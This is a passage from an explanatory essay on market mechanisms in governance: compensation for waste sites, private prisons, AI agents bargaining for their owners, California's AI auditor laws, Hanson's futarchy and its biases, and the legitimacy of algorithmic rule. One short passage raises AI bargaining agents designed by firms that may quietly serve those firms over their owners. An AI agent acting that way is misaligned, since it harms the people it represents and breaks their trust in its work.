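Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the money had displaced a sense of civic duty. Residents who would accept the waste because it had to go somewhere were less willing to take it for money. Other economists would first consider more ordinary explanations. A large payment might suggest a large danger, though Frey and Oberholzer-Gee checked for this and found little sign of it. Some residents may have been holding out for more. The money was also hypothetical, and everyone was asked first without an offer of payment and then with one, so some may have been reacting to what looked like a bribe after a plain request.

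The result poses a problem for the Kaldor-Hicks test, which assumes that an offer of payment will, if anything, make a willing host more willing. The result doesn't show that compensation generally backfires. The canton's voters rejected the site in 1995 and again in 2002.

### Who may punish in the public's name

Governments also use markets when they hire companies to do public work. In *The Case Against Privatization* (2013), Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel argue that companies cannot carry out some public acts, above all punishment, on the community's behalf. In their view, a prison sentence is the community's response to a crime only if the people carrying it out defer to the community's judgment about what to do. Officials can defer in this way because politicians continually shape their practice and can intervene in it. A contractor acts on its own reading of a contract, so its treatment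 of prisoners, however humane, is not the community's punishment. Israel's Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in 2009, when it struck down the law allowing the country's first private prison, which had not yet held any prisoners.

Chiara Cordelli, in *The Privatized State* (2020), worries more about discretion. No contract can foresee every case, so private providers end up deciding what people are entitled to, though they have no standing to decide in everyone's name. In her view, this partly restores a condition the state exists to end, in which some people's rights depend on the private will of others.

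*The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by the economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, also starts from the fact that contracts cannot cover everything. A private owner keeps whatever he saves, so he has a strong incentive to cut costs, even in ways that damage quality the contract doesn't mention. That is a reason to keep prisons public, because a guard's use of force is hard to specify, and to let companies collect rubbish, which is easier to specify. This argument depends on results. If a private prison matched a public one on safety, reoffending and every other observable result, Hart and his colleagues would no longer object to it, but Dorfman and Harel would object as much as before.

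Economists can add that civil servants also have discretion and private motives, and that public employment doesn't make a guard defer to anyone. This is a fair objection to Dorfman and Harel's account of officials. It is weaker against Cordelli, who can reply that bad public administration has the same defect and also needs reform.

### AI agents that bargain for their owners

Coase's bargains mostly fail because bargaining takes too much time, effort and money, and AI might greatly reduce all three. Krier (2025), in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines that everybody has a personal AI agent that negotiates with millions of others based on its owner's preferences. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In his example, a parent's agent announces a high price for diesel lorries entering the street because her child has asthma. A lorry's agent compares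 the fee with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour goes into labour, the other agents drop their prices and clear the road for her.

In February 2026, the British public research agency ARIA published a programme thesis in which Obadia (2026) envisages AI agents that faithfully represent people in negotiations.

Krier acknowledges that agents cannot set the starting rights. Whether the parent owns clean air or the haulier owns the right to pollute is, he writes, "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He would begin with the rights that courts have built up over centuries and let democratic politics change them. The state would also enforce contracts and forbid some acts at any price, such as making a pathogen. Collective choice therefore remains in his scheme, and in one way becomes more important, because a single vote on starting rights would shape millions of later deals.

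Poverty is a harder problem for private bargaining. Krier himself gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash. Suppose residents own the clean air on their street. Those on a rich street ask 5 euros per lorry, and those on a poor street, who need the income, ask 50 cents. A depot sends all 200 of its daily lorries down the poor street, where residents earn 100 euros a day between them and breathe the fumes. Everyone consented, but the effect is the same as a city policy of routing lorries past poor children, which nobody proposed or voted on.

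Krier suggests public vouchers for agents, so that everyone has a competent negotiator. A reader commenting on the essay on the Cosmos Institute's site objected that the rich would still have better agents. Even if all agents were equally good, one whose client has 50 euros could bid only 50 euros. Two of Krier's other ideas do more to address unequal wealth. He would consider giving everyone a basic allocation to bargain with, and he would settle some matters, such as a neighbourhood's character, by equal votes instead of bids. But someone has to decide which matters go to a vote, and if the agents or the companies that run them decide, the community has lost a choice about its aims.

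Cheap computing also doesn't remove people's incentive to lie, which is a transaction cost. Krier describes homeowners who privately enter the lowest price they would accept from a developer, after which software makes a single joint offer and pays everyone the same. He thinks honesty then becomes the best strategy, but an owner can still gain by lying. Suppose ten owners have minimums running from 10,000 to 19,000 euros and all ten must agree, so the common price has to be 19,000. If one of them claims 24,000 instead and the developer can afford 25,000 each, all ten owners receive 5,000 more. If the developer can afford only 20,000 each, the lie prevents a deal that everyone would have accepted.

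Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it isn't certain in advance that they should trade, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens. Krier proposes taxing people on the price they claim. This would discourage them from bluffing with absurd prices, but a pensioner who really wouldn't leave her home for less than a million euros would have to pay tax on a million.

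It also matters whom the agents serve. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Peyman Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to cut transaction costs dramatically, but they also expect firms to design the agents and make money from them. Krier relies on competition to weed out disloyal agents. That should work where owners can tell they got a bad deal, but less well in a market whose appeal is that owners no longer follow the bargaining.

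### Competing regulators and California's SB 813

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, would use competition more narrowly, to find ways of meeting public goals. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments set the outcomes AI companies must achieve, such as a limit on a certain kind of accident, and license private regulators to make sure the companies achieve them. Every company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw licences from those that failed.

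The obvious danger is that companies will shop for a lenient regulator. Checking regulators' results helps if failures are frequent, but when disasters are rare, a careless regulator can go years without one. A regulator that tolerates a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe has about a 90% chance of a spotless record after ten years.

California considered something similar in a bill whose successive versions are reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An early version would have had the Attorney General designate private regulators for three years at a time. If a certified system injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

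The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 provides for accrediting AI auditors but lacks the public target and compulsory customers that a regulatory market would need. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must set criteria for the verifiers and develop procedures for deciding whether to suspend them, but the law sets no safety outcome for AI systems to meet. It also doesn't require developers to hire a verifier. If a developer does hire one and is later sued, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, accurately calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial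 Intelligence Safety Risks*.

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the law will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register, and it bars auditors from checking their own earlier work. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the law, said that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", as CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But neither of the two laws requires a developer to commission an audit, so both still allow developers to assess their own systems.

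SB 813 also lets verifiers take payment from the companies they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the verdict. There is good evidence that this safeguard is too weak. Esther Duflo and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their auditors. The auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories they audited polluted less.

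California may soon go further under recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November 2026, from a process whose expert advisers included Hadfield. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards and require companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These changes would add the public standard and the mandatory verification that SB 813 lacks. They would also make the payment rule matter more, because a company that must buy verification has a stronger reason to look for a lenient verifier than one that volunteered. Gujarat's remedy of assigning auditors by lot and paying them from a common fund would prevent companies from choosing their verifiers, but it would also remove most of the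 competition that Hadfield and Clark were counting on.

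## Decision markets: letting bets choose policies

Hadfield and Clark would have governments set safety targets and let private regulators compete to meet them. Robin Hanson's futarchy would divide the work of governing a whole country in a similar way. Representatives would define welfare, and people betting their own money would choose the laws. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson (2000) responds to thirty-three objections to the idea. He doesn't claim to know that it would succeed, but wants to find out whether the design is worth testing. He would try it first in companies, then in a government agency, and only later in a nation.

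### From a bet to a law

Representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which Hanson calls GDP+, and assign agencies to publish its value. The measure might start from gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, and add lifespan, leisure, the environment or happiness. Anyone who paid a fee could then propose a policy.

For each proposal, an exchange opens two markets. In both, traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one euro for every point of welfare the agencies later record. Trades in one market stand only if the government adopts the policy, and trades in the other stand only if it doesn't. Suppose a trader pays 92 euros for a contract that depends on a new flood insurance law. If the law passes, she makes 3 euros if welfare is 95 and loses 2 if it is 90. If the law fails, the exchange cancels the trade and returns her 92 euros. So she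 only has to consider what happens if the law passes, and she will pay at most one euro for each point of welfare she expects in that case. The market price combines the estimates of everyone who trades.

When the price with the policy is clearly above the price without it, the policy becomes law immediately, without a vote in parliament. Hanson's example of a clear gap is one at least twice the usual difference between buying and selling prices, in each of two consecutive weeks. In the same example, the fee for proposing a policy is 100,000 dollars, and a proposer whose policy passes receives ten times that amount.

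Courts could strike down policies that violate a bill of rights, and markets could not approve policies that substantially change how the agencies measure welfare. Hanson also gives another market a veto. Its traders bet on welfare as representatives will define it a year from now, and a proposal fails if the traders clearly expect it to do harm. Suppose a proposal to scrap the water rules looks good because GDP+ leaves out river pollution. Traders who expect representatives to correct this omission within a year could block the proposal.

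Decision markets would change an independent central bank less than most institutions, because it already works towards a mandate that parliament wrote. Hanson imagines three markets each week to estimate how the economy would do if interest rates rose, fell or stayed the same. Market prices would then determine the rate, and the committee that now sets it would no longer have any decisions to make.

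### Hanson's case for speculators

*Futarchy*, Hanson's short manifesto for letting bets choose policies, starts from the observation that many poor countries, including democracies, have adopted policies that hurt nearly everybody in them, and that usually somebody knew beforehand that they would. Hanson argues that putting experts in charge would not solve the problem, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the people who knew most. A betting market needs no official list of experts, because people who know that they know little stay out, and people who overrate themselves lose money until they stop. Hanson wants prices to pool scattered knowledge about the effects of laws, as Hayek thought they did for tin and shipping.

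Hanson's evidence comes mostly from ordinary forecasting. Betting markets came closer than major polls to the results of US presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons, and they beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales in 6 of 8. Orange juice futures improved on the government's weather forecasts. These results are good, but bets on elections or printer sales can be settled within months, and the election bets did not decide who became president. Futarchy needs traders to estimate how a law will affect a whole country over many years, compared with not having the law. Hanson also acknowledged that no study had directly compared speculative markets with academic-style institutions, which are probably the most serious alternative for a government that wants better advice.

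The case for trying some new way of choosing policies is stronger than the case for decision markets in particular. Hanson cites surveys in which only 29% of American adults could name their congressman, and case studies in which governments hired academic experts to justify what they had already decided. Traders who bet on a tariff they know nothing about lose money, a penalty that uninformed voters almost entirely avoid.

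### Whether voters would keep the values

Hanson told the podcast Clearer Thinking (2023) that he wants to change how a democracy gathers information and leave the part about values alone. His colleague Tyler Cowen argues in *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (2007) that values and beliefs do not separate so easily, so he bets against futarchy, and against its success if a country tried it.

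The formula for GDP+ shows what he might mean. In one version, Hanson adds up the square root of each group's output. Two regions that produce 100 each then score 20 together. If one produces 196 and the other 4, total output is still 200, but the score falls to 16. The choice of root is a judgement about how much inequality matters. Hanson also suggests, as an example, giving any person anywhere 10% of a citizen's weight, and allies, possible children and likely migrants 50%. As with the weights for flood plans, representatives would have to agree on numbers they now have good reasons to avoid.

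Hanson proposes building the measure gradually. Representatives start with GDP, and anyone who wants to change the formula points to a choice, real or imagined, that it gets wrong. Opponents point to choices that the new formula would get wrong, and a vote decides which mistakes are more acceptable. This procedure is sensible, and it would expose arguments that budget negotiations often hide.

Representatives could still choose policies themselves through how they define GDP+. If they wanted a particular road, they could add a large bonus to GDP+ for building it, and traders would then have to approve the road. Hanson would let courts strike down such definitions, and adds that at worst the country would return to something like ordinary democracy.

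The opposite problem, in which traders end up choosing what to measure, is harder to prevent. One town's embankment is too small to have a visible effect on national welfare, so a national market could never clearly approve it. Hanson proposes that the market approve general policies instead, such as a rule that a stadium gets built whenever traders expect it to raise some narrower measure, like regional welfare or the stadium's own profits. The traders would choose that measure because they expected its use to raise GDP+, but most of the decisions that people notice in their own town would then depend on a measure no representative had voted for. Representatives could insist on approving each of these measures themselves, but they would then have hundreds of formulas to write instead of one.

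The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz has proposed a rival scheme called predictocracy, in which traders predict how evaluators will later judge each decision. Hanson quotes his point that evaluators may judge badly, but the legislature may also define GDP+ badly, and it is not obvious which would be worse. Evaluators can consider things that nobody thought to put in a formula. But citizens would know less in advance about what their government was trying to achieve.

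### Policies for bad times

Even if representatives write a perfect measure of welfare, the prices can still mislead, because they estimate how welfare goes when the government adopts a policy, which can differ from the policy's effect on welfare.

Imagine that welfare is 100 in good times and 80 in bad, that each is equally likely, and that a policy adds 5 points in both. Officials can see trouble coming before traders can, and they treat the policy as a remedy. They adopt it in 90% of bad times and only 10% of good ones. A trader who asks how welfare will turn out if they adopt it should expect mostly bad times:

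Price with the policy: 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 105 = 87

Price without it: 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 100 = 98

Market prices favour rejecting a policy that always helps, even though no trader has made a mistake. Anyone who paid 95 for the contract with the policy, reasoning that it adds 5 points to an average of 90, would lose 8 euros on average. The price with the policy is 11 points lower than the price without it because the policy's real benefit of 5 points is outweighed by a 16-point reduction, which arises because adoption is a sign of worse conditions. If officials decided by tossing a coin, adoption would not be evidence about conditions, and the prices would be 95 with the policy and 90 without it.

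The same thing happens with hospitals, whose patients die more often than people at home. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 blog post, gave an early example of a futarchy that chooses wrongly for this reason. Hanson had already raised the problem in his own paper, using the example of a company board that knows more about its chief executive than outside traders do. He now calls it decision selection bias and explains it with the same kind of case in a later post, *Decision Selection Bias*.

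The Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson helped design and the US government nearly opened, would have been especially exposed to this bias. It was meant to estimate how political trends in the Middle East would depend on what the United States did. The government cancelled it in July 2003 after opponents labelled it "terrorism futures". *Conditional Markets*, a set of Hanson's slides in the project's archive, compares the chance of war if American troops move with the chance if they stay, and lists selection bias among the possible problems. Presidents often move troops because secret reports point to war. Traders would then be right to expect war more often after a troop movement, even if moving troops made war less likely. Opponents in 2003 objected mainly that betting on such events was indecent, but a president who read the prices as advice might also have kept home troops that would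 have deterred a war.

### When the market itself decides

One of Hanson's remedies is to have market prices determine the decision instead of officials. No official could then use private knowledge to sway the result, so a policy's adoption should no longer reveal what officials know. Otherwise, he would let informed insiders trade, so that prices reflect what they know.

In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued that choosing policies by market price does not remove the bias. One of his examples uses two coins. Everyone knows that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay one euro if it lands heads. When trading closes, the organisers toss the coin with the higher price and refund every bet on the other.

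A is the better coin to toss given what traders know at the start, but they should pay more for B. If someone learns that B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organisers will toss it, and early buyers will win. If someone learns that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and early buyers will get their money back. The refund protects them from bad news that their bids should take into account. Dynomight also argued that no payout formula can make traders always bid what they believe. He still favours more such markets, as one piece of evidence among others.

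In his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices are badly biased in Dynomight's examples. He attributes the bias to new information arriving after a price forms but before anyone decides. The bias disappears if no information arrives between the last price and the decision. In the coin example, if nobody has learned anything about coin B by the final minute, a trader who expects no more news values its contract at 59 cents and coin A's at 60, so the organisers toss A.

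This is a good reply to the coins as Dynomight describes them. But real decision rules tend to average prices over days or weeks, because a rule based only on the final minute would reward whoever pushed the price in that minute. Suppose trading lasts two weeks, the organisers compare average prices, and there is an even chance that the truth about B comes out after one week. In the first week B is worth about 74 cents, because the organisers will toss it unless it turns out to be the tails coin. If no news comes, its price drops to 59 cents in the second week. Its average is still about 67 cents, so the organisers toss B even though everyone in the market would prefer A.

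The loss here is tiny, and a rule that required a lead in each week separately, as Hanson's does, would avoid it. But any timetable involves a tradeoff, because a long window lets outdated prices influence the decision and a short one makes manipulation at the end cheaper.

Some critics go further and argue that traders' beliefs alone can produce the bias, without any secret or trick coin. Imagine a monument that lowers welfare by one point in good times and bad. If traders come to believe that the market approves monuments in 90% of good times and 10% of bad ones, the price with the monument is 97 and the price without it is 82, so the market approves it. As it stands, this argument contradicts its own assumption, because a market with those prices would approve the monument in bad times too, and traders could then infer nothing about the economy from approval. The bias could last only if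 traders' scattered information about the economy kept influencing which price was higher. That may happen, but nobody has shown how often.

### Deciding some policies by lottery

Random decisions remove the bias in principle, because a coin toss doesn't depend on the economy. But a government would need many of them. In the example of the policy for bad times, if officials let a coin decide 5% of cases and otherwise carried on as before, the prices would move only from 87 and 98 to 87.4 and 97.6. Officials would have to leave more than two thirds of their decisions to chance before the market favoured the policy, even though it always helps.

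A cheaper method is to make some decisions by coin flip and count only the bets on those. Traders then have to forecast what the policy does when chance selects it, so their prices reflect its real effect. The government can use these prices to make all its other decisions, and it refunds the bets on them. But if only one decision in twenty is made by coin flip, a trader who spots an error has to tie up money in a bet that will probably be refunded. The rule also helps anyone who wants to move the price for other reasons, because he keeps his influence over every decision but risks his money on only one in twenty.

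For the prices to be informative, the government must also follow the lottery's result, even when that means adopting a policy traders think harmful or rejecting one they think good. Medical trials also assign treatments at random, but the patients have agreed to take part, and doctors shouldn't run a trial if they already know which treatment is better. Citizens might reasonably accept a lottery over the design of a tax form, but it is hard to imagine a minister telling flooded households that the government rejected their embankment by chance, even though traders favoured it.

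Letting insiders trade also creates a political problem, because a civil servant who knows that a recession is coming would have to be free to bet on it. Hanson would make company insiders trade under their own names so that others can allow for their motives, and a government could adopt the same rule. He also suggests publishing the economic data that central bankers now receive in private. This seems better wherever secrecy isn't essential, because it removes the officials' advantage without asking them to bet on their own decisions.

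### A minister's veto

Letting a minister veto any policy the market approves would satisfy one of the conditions of final authority, but it can also distort the prices she relies on.

Suppose the policy that always adds 5 points needs approval from both the market and the minister, who has a confidential report on the economy. Like the officials in the earlier example, she would approve it in 90% of bad times and 10% of good ones. The contract that depends on adoption now also depends on her consent, so its price is 87. If the market always rejects the policy, rejection reveals nothing about the economy, and the price without the policy is 90. Since 87 is lower than 90, the market rejects the policy every time. The minister never gets to use her veto, and the country goes without a policy that would have helped every year.

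The damage comes from her private information, not her power to refuse. If she published the report before trading closed, traders would compare 85 with 80 in bad times and 105 with 100 in good times, and the market would approve the policy in both. For the same reason, a veto does little harm when traders can see the grounds for it in the proposal itself, such as a breach of a constitutional right. It also does little harm if a parliamentary committee decides, before trading opens, which proposals may go to the market.

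Parliament could also keep the power to repeal laws. If the exchange lets bets stand after a repeal, traders will account for the chance of repeal when they price a law, so the price will reflect what the country would actually get. But repeal helps little after irreversible damage, such as the bulldozing of a valley.

Hanson's own design gives representatives less power than this. They would define welfare and oversee its measurement, so they would still set the aim and have much of the power to judge results. But they could no longer refuse or reverse a particular policy directly. If they came to hate a law that the market had passed, they would have to change the definition of welfare and wait for somebody to propose the repeal. Courts would keep a narrow power to refuse or reverse policies.

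### Rich traders and self-interested proposers

If market prices decide policy, rich people might trade to move prices and get the policies they want. Hanson replies that even the richest person has little money compared with all other speculators together, and that anyone who pushes a price away from the truth offers easy profits to traders who know better. So a manipulator attracts better-informed people to the market, and prices may end up more accurate than before. Hanson cites laboratory experiments he ran with colleagues, published in 2006 and 2007, and field evidence that includes a 1998 experiment with racetrack bets. Manipulators in these studies did not make prices less accurate.

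He also thinks the rich would have less influence than they do now, unless they know proportionally more, because they lose money whenever they bet without knowing better. If that isn't enough, a country could cap what each person may stake, or tax the rich. Comparing betting markets with current politics is fairer than critics often allow, since money already buys advertising, lobbyists and access to ministers. But a nurse who knows from her ward that a hospital closure will kill patients, and has only 200 euros to bet, would still hardly move the price. She would have to persuade richer traders that she is right. In an election her vote would count as much as theirs, although people who know nothing about her hospital might outvote her.

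The defence against manipulation assumes that enough other people will bet heavily on the other side. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, posted in 2026 on a research forum for the Ethereum blockchain, gives reasons why they may not. It analyses organisations that approve a proposal when traders expect it to raise the price of the organisation's own token, a tradable digital asset somewhat like a share. Someone who would gain a lot from a proposal can afford to lose money supporting it, while each of the many people it would harm has little reason to oppose it. A proposer can also leave important details vague, so that doubters hesitate to bet against something he may know to be good. When a proposal fails, the exchange refunds the bets that depended on its passing, so an unsuccessful attempt costs little beyond the fee. Hanson's example of a 100,000-dollar fee, refunded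 tenfold if the proposal passes, would deter frivolous proposals, but it would also add a prize of nearly a million dollars for getting one through.

Decision markets can reward threats. Suppose a supplier demands an overpriced contract and will do damage if the organisation refuses. Passing the proposal is then better than rejecting it, so the market price is accurate and the supplier gets the contract. A parliament can try to deter such threats by adopting a policy of never paying, although parliaments often give in too. A decision market that compares two futures, one proposal at a time, cannot make that commitment.

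According to the analysis, human reviewers should reject proposals with abusive terms before trading starts, but this gives the reviewers power of their own, since they could approve their own proposals and block their rivals'. The analysis does not settle whether a better design could work without reviewers.

One reader doubted that the problem matters much in practice. He argued that if an organisation approved a proposal that took 2% of its value, traders would expect similar proposals to follow and would value the token at much more than 2% less, so the proposal would fail. Someone replied that passing one bad proposal doesn't obviously make the next more likely to pass, since the same rule applies to each.

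For a government, the reviewers are the easier half of the problem, because democracies have long experience with bodies that control an agenda. Parliaments publish their committees' reasons and replace committee members, and a government could do the same with reviewers. The early check is also compatible with accurate prices, unlike a late secret veto. But people, and not only prices, would then decide which policies the country considers, which brings back much of the politics that futarchy was supposed to confine to the choice of values.

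### Optimism's grants contest

No country has adopted futarchy, and most practical experience with it comes from blockchain organisations. The blockchain project Ethereum (2014) presented Hanson's idea on its blog as a way to run a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), whose members usually own tokens and vote in proportion to them. Futarchy would replace these votes, in which turnout is often low. *Futarchy in decentralized science* (2025), which examined 13 DAOs that fund or support research, mentions a vote in October 2024 in which six of roughly 470 token holders took part.

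The same study simulated futarchy on past proposals of one such organisation, VitaDAO, and found that it would have led to the same decisions the members made every time. This is weak evidence about futarchy, because the simulation used no markets. The researchers chose the expected results themselves, after they knew what had happened.

A trial in 2025 did use live traders. Optimism, which runs software for a family of connected blockchains called the Superchain, wanted to fund projects that would attract deposits there. A decision market and Optimism's usual grants council each chose five projects from the same list of 22, with a grant of 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens for each project. Forecasters used play money to bet on how much each project's deposits would grow between 20 March and 12 June. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports 5,898 trades by 430 forecasters, after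 the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. Nearly nine in ten forecasters had never taken part in Optimism's governance.

| | Decision market | Grants council |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by both | Rocket Pool, SuperForm | Rocket Pool, SuperForm |
| Chosen by one | Balancer & Beets, Avantis, Polynomial | Extra Finance, Gyroscope, Reservoir |
| Pattern of results | The two best performers and the single worst | Closer to the middle |

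Deposits in the market's choices grew by about $32.5 million more than those in the council's initial top five. Most of the difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. Each side chose three projects that the other did not, so a single success could decide the comparison, and Optimism warns against drawing strong conclusions from it.

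The market's forecasts were much less accurate than its ranking. Traders expected the five winners to gain a total of about 239 million dollars, but the actual gain was about 31 million. They expected the most, 59 million, from Rocket Pool, whose recorded deposits stayed at zero, apparently because of confusion over which deposits counted. Optimism blames possible attempts to steer the grants and the use of play money, which meant traders lost no real money by overestimating. Both explanations are plausible, and the contest's results don't show which mattered more. An error that inflates every forecast equally doesn't change the ranking, but Optimism could not have used these forecasts to judge whether any of the grants was worth paying for.

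One council member said the comparison was also unfair to the council, which normally examines detailed plans and negotiates with applicants but this time had little more than names on a spreadsheet. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual process. Either way, the trial did not compare the market with that process.

### Deposits and token prices as measures

Optimism's market ranked projects by how much their deposits would grow, not by how much of that growth a grant would cause. If one project's deposits would grow by $40 million without a grant and $41 million with one, it would rank above a project whose deposits would grow by nothing without a grant and $10 million with one, even though the grant would add ten times as much to the second project. To measure the grant's effect, the organisers would have needed to compare each project's prices with and without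 the grant, as Hanson's scheme requires.

Deposits are also a questionable goal in themselves. Their dollar value rises when the deposited tokens become more expensive, even if nobody deposits anything new. A project could also do well on this measure by paying people to deposit money temporarily. The total doesn't show whether depositors' money is safe or whether it will leave when the incentives run out, and twelve weeks is too short to find out.

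Other blockchain organisations bet on the price of their own token. MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, is the best-known example. It compares what traders will pay for its token if a proposal passes with what they will pay if it fails. No agency has to measure the token price, and it reflects expectations about the distant future as well as the next twelve weeks. *Futarchy in decentralized science* nevertheless preferred explicit goals, such as raising a certain sum or starting a company. The tokens of young research organisations trade too rarely, and follow the wider cryptocurrency market too closely, for their prices to be a good measure of research quality.

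A token's price also reflects only what token holders can expect to gain. If a research organisation could discover either a cheap cure that anyone may copy or an expensive one that it owns, decisions based on its token price would favour the expensive one, and patients without tokens would have no say. This may be acceptable for a private company, because laws and regulators protect other people from it. But if a state chose its laws by the price of its bonds, no higher authority would protect people from the state.

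Even with a broad measure of welfare, traders would ignore the risk of a collapse that destroys the market itself. Suppose a policy adds 5 points to welfare but carries a 2% chance of such a collapse. Traders would price the policy as if the collapse could not happen, because no bet would pay out if it did. Hanson proposes that the agencies estimate, after the fact, how close the country came to destruction and subtract that from the year's welfare, which would make the bets depend on an official judgement about a disaster that did not occur.

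## Whether rule by algorithm can be legitimate

Hanson defends decision markets because he expects countries that let them choose policies to end up better off. Supporters of AI in government can also argue from results, and for some decisions they have better evidence.

Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 8% of eligible claimants, while a program would wrongly refuse 3%. If 100,000 eligible people apply each year, insisting on human judgement costs 5,000 of them money that the law promised them. The argument for the program runs:

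1. A decision-maker has the right to rule to the extent that it produces good results for the people it governs.
2. For some public decisions, machines produce better results than officials.
3. So machines have the better claim to make those decisions, and refusing to use them harms the people governed.

Philosophers use "legitimacy" to mean the right to rule, as distinct from the power to do so. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right to competent decisions from anyone who holds political power over them, and concludes that in most cases only sufficiently competent citizens should vote. He was writing about voters, but a right to competent decisions is just as much a reason to replace a careless caseworker, whether with a better caseworker or with a program.

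The second premise is plausible for narrow predictions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared New York judges with a program that predicted which defendants would fail to return to court. The paper estimated that using the program could have cut such failures by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 42% without more failures. This was a simulation, and judges may care about things it left out, such as whether a defendant would lose his job if jailed.

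In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher rejects the view that legitimacy depends only on results. A court that tortured witnesses might, he points out, reach more accurate verdicts, but few people would think the accuracy gave it the right to judge them. He also rejects the view that only procedure matters, because a respectful procedure can lead to terrible decisions. He weighs both, so good results count in a machine's favour but don't settle whether its rule is legitimate.

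### Experts and bosses

People argued for epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, long before anyone proposed that computers should rule. They argued that political questions have right answers, that a few people know those answers best, and that those people should therefore rule. Some democrats deny that there are right answers, and others deny that knowledge of them is so unequal. According to Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), the philosopher David Estlund finds neither denial conclusive and instead rejects the inference that people who know best should rule.

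Estlund calls that step the expert/boss fallacy. In a 2006 Cato Unbound debate with Bryan Caplan, an economist who thought economists knew best about policy, he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, we would have to decide whether Catholicism is true before we could say whether Catholics may rule everyone else. Estlund thinks expertise justifies authority only if people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept the claim to expertise. Those views don't all have to be right, but they can't be crazy or vicious. Even if economists do know best, a reasonable citizen might suspect that they share a bias nobody has yet thought to test for.

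The same suspicion applies to software. A program may do better on every test its makers ran and still have a fault that none of them covered. People may also disagree about what doing better means, as they did over COMPAS. But the suspicion has less force when everybody accepts the test. It would be odd to reject a flood-forecasting program on these grounds after it had been right for 20 years.

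Brennan accepts that epistocracy seems to fail this kind of test, but he thinks universal suffrage is a worse injustice because it lets incompetent people exercise power over others. Estlund's answer, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), depends on the claim that giving some citizens more votes ranks them above others, while giving everyone one vote does not. On that point, rule by a machine might do better than rule by an elite of economists, since all citizens could rank equally below the machine in competence. Whether it would avoid ranking some citizens above others depends on who built the machine, who can adjust it and whether everyone else can understand what it does.

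### Danaher's argument from opacity

Danaher borrows the structure of Estlund's argument and applies it to what he calls algocracy, a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so structure and limit how people can take part. Machines don't have to seize power for this to happen, and people can still hold every office. Nor is he mainly worried about governments collecting data secretly, which is a problem of privacy. His concern is that people may be unable to understand the basis of decisions even when nobody is hiding anything. His argument is:

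1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise rests on the moral equality of citizens. Danaher says a tax office can't justify coercing people by telling them only that its program picks out likely evaders. They must be able to examine and challenge the factors that make the program work, though they don't need to follow every line of code.

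Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. A traditional storekeeper puts books with books, and anyone can learn the system. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is room, so unrelated products sit side by side and workers can't find anything without its directions. They understand that the purpose is to save space, but they can't do the job or check it on their own. Danaher fears that public administration could become like this through a series of useful improvements.

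Better design could help in principle, but he sees three obstacles. First, companies treat their code as a trade secret, and governments hide theirs so that people cannot game it. Second, machine-learning systems derive their own rules from data, often in a form that even their programmers cannot interpret. Third, each new program depends on older ones, so understanding one may explain little about the result. Even if a small group of programmers understood everything, citizens would still face an epistocracy, or rule by those with superior knowledge.

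### Resistance and accommodation

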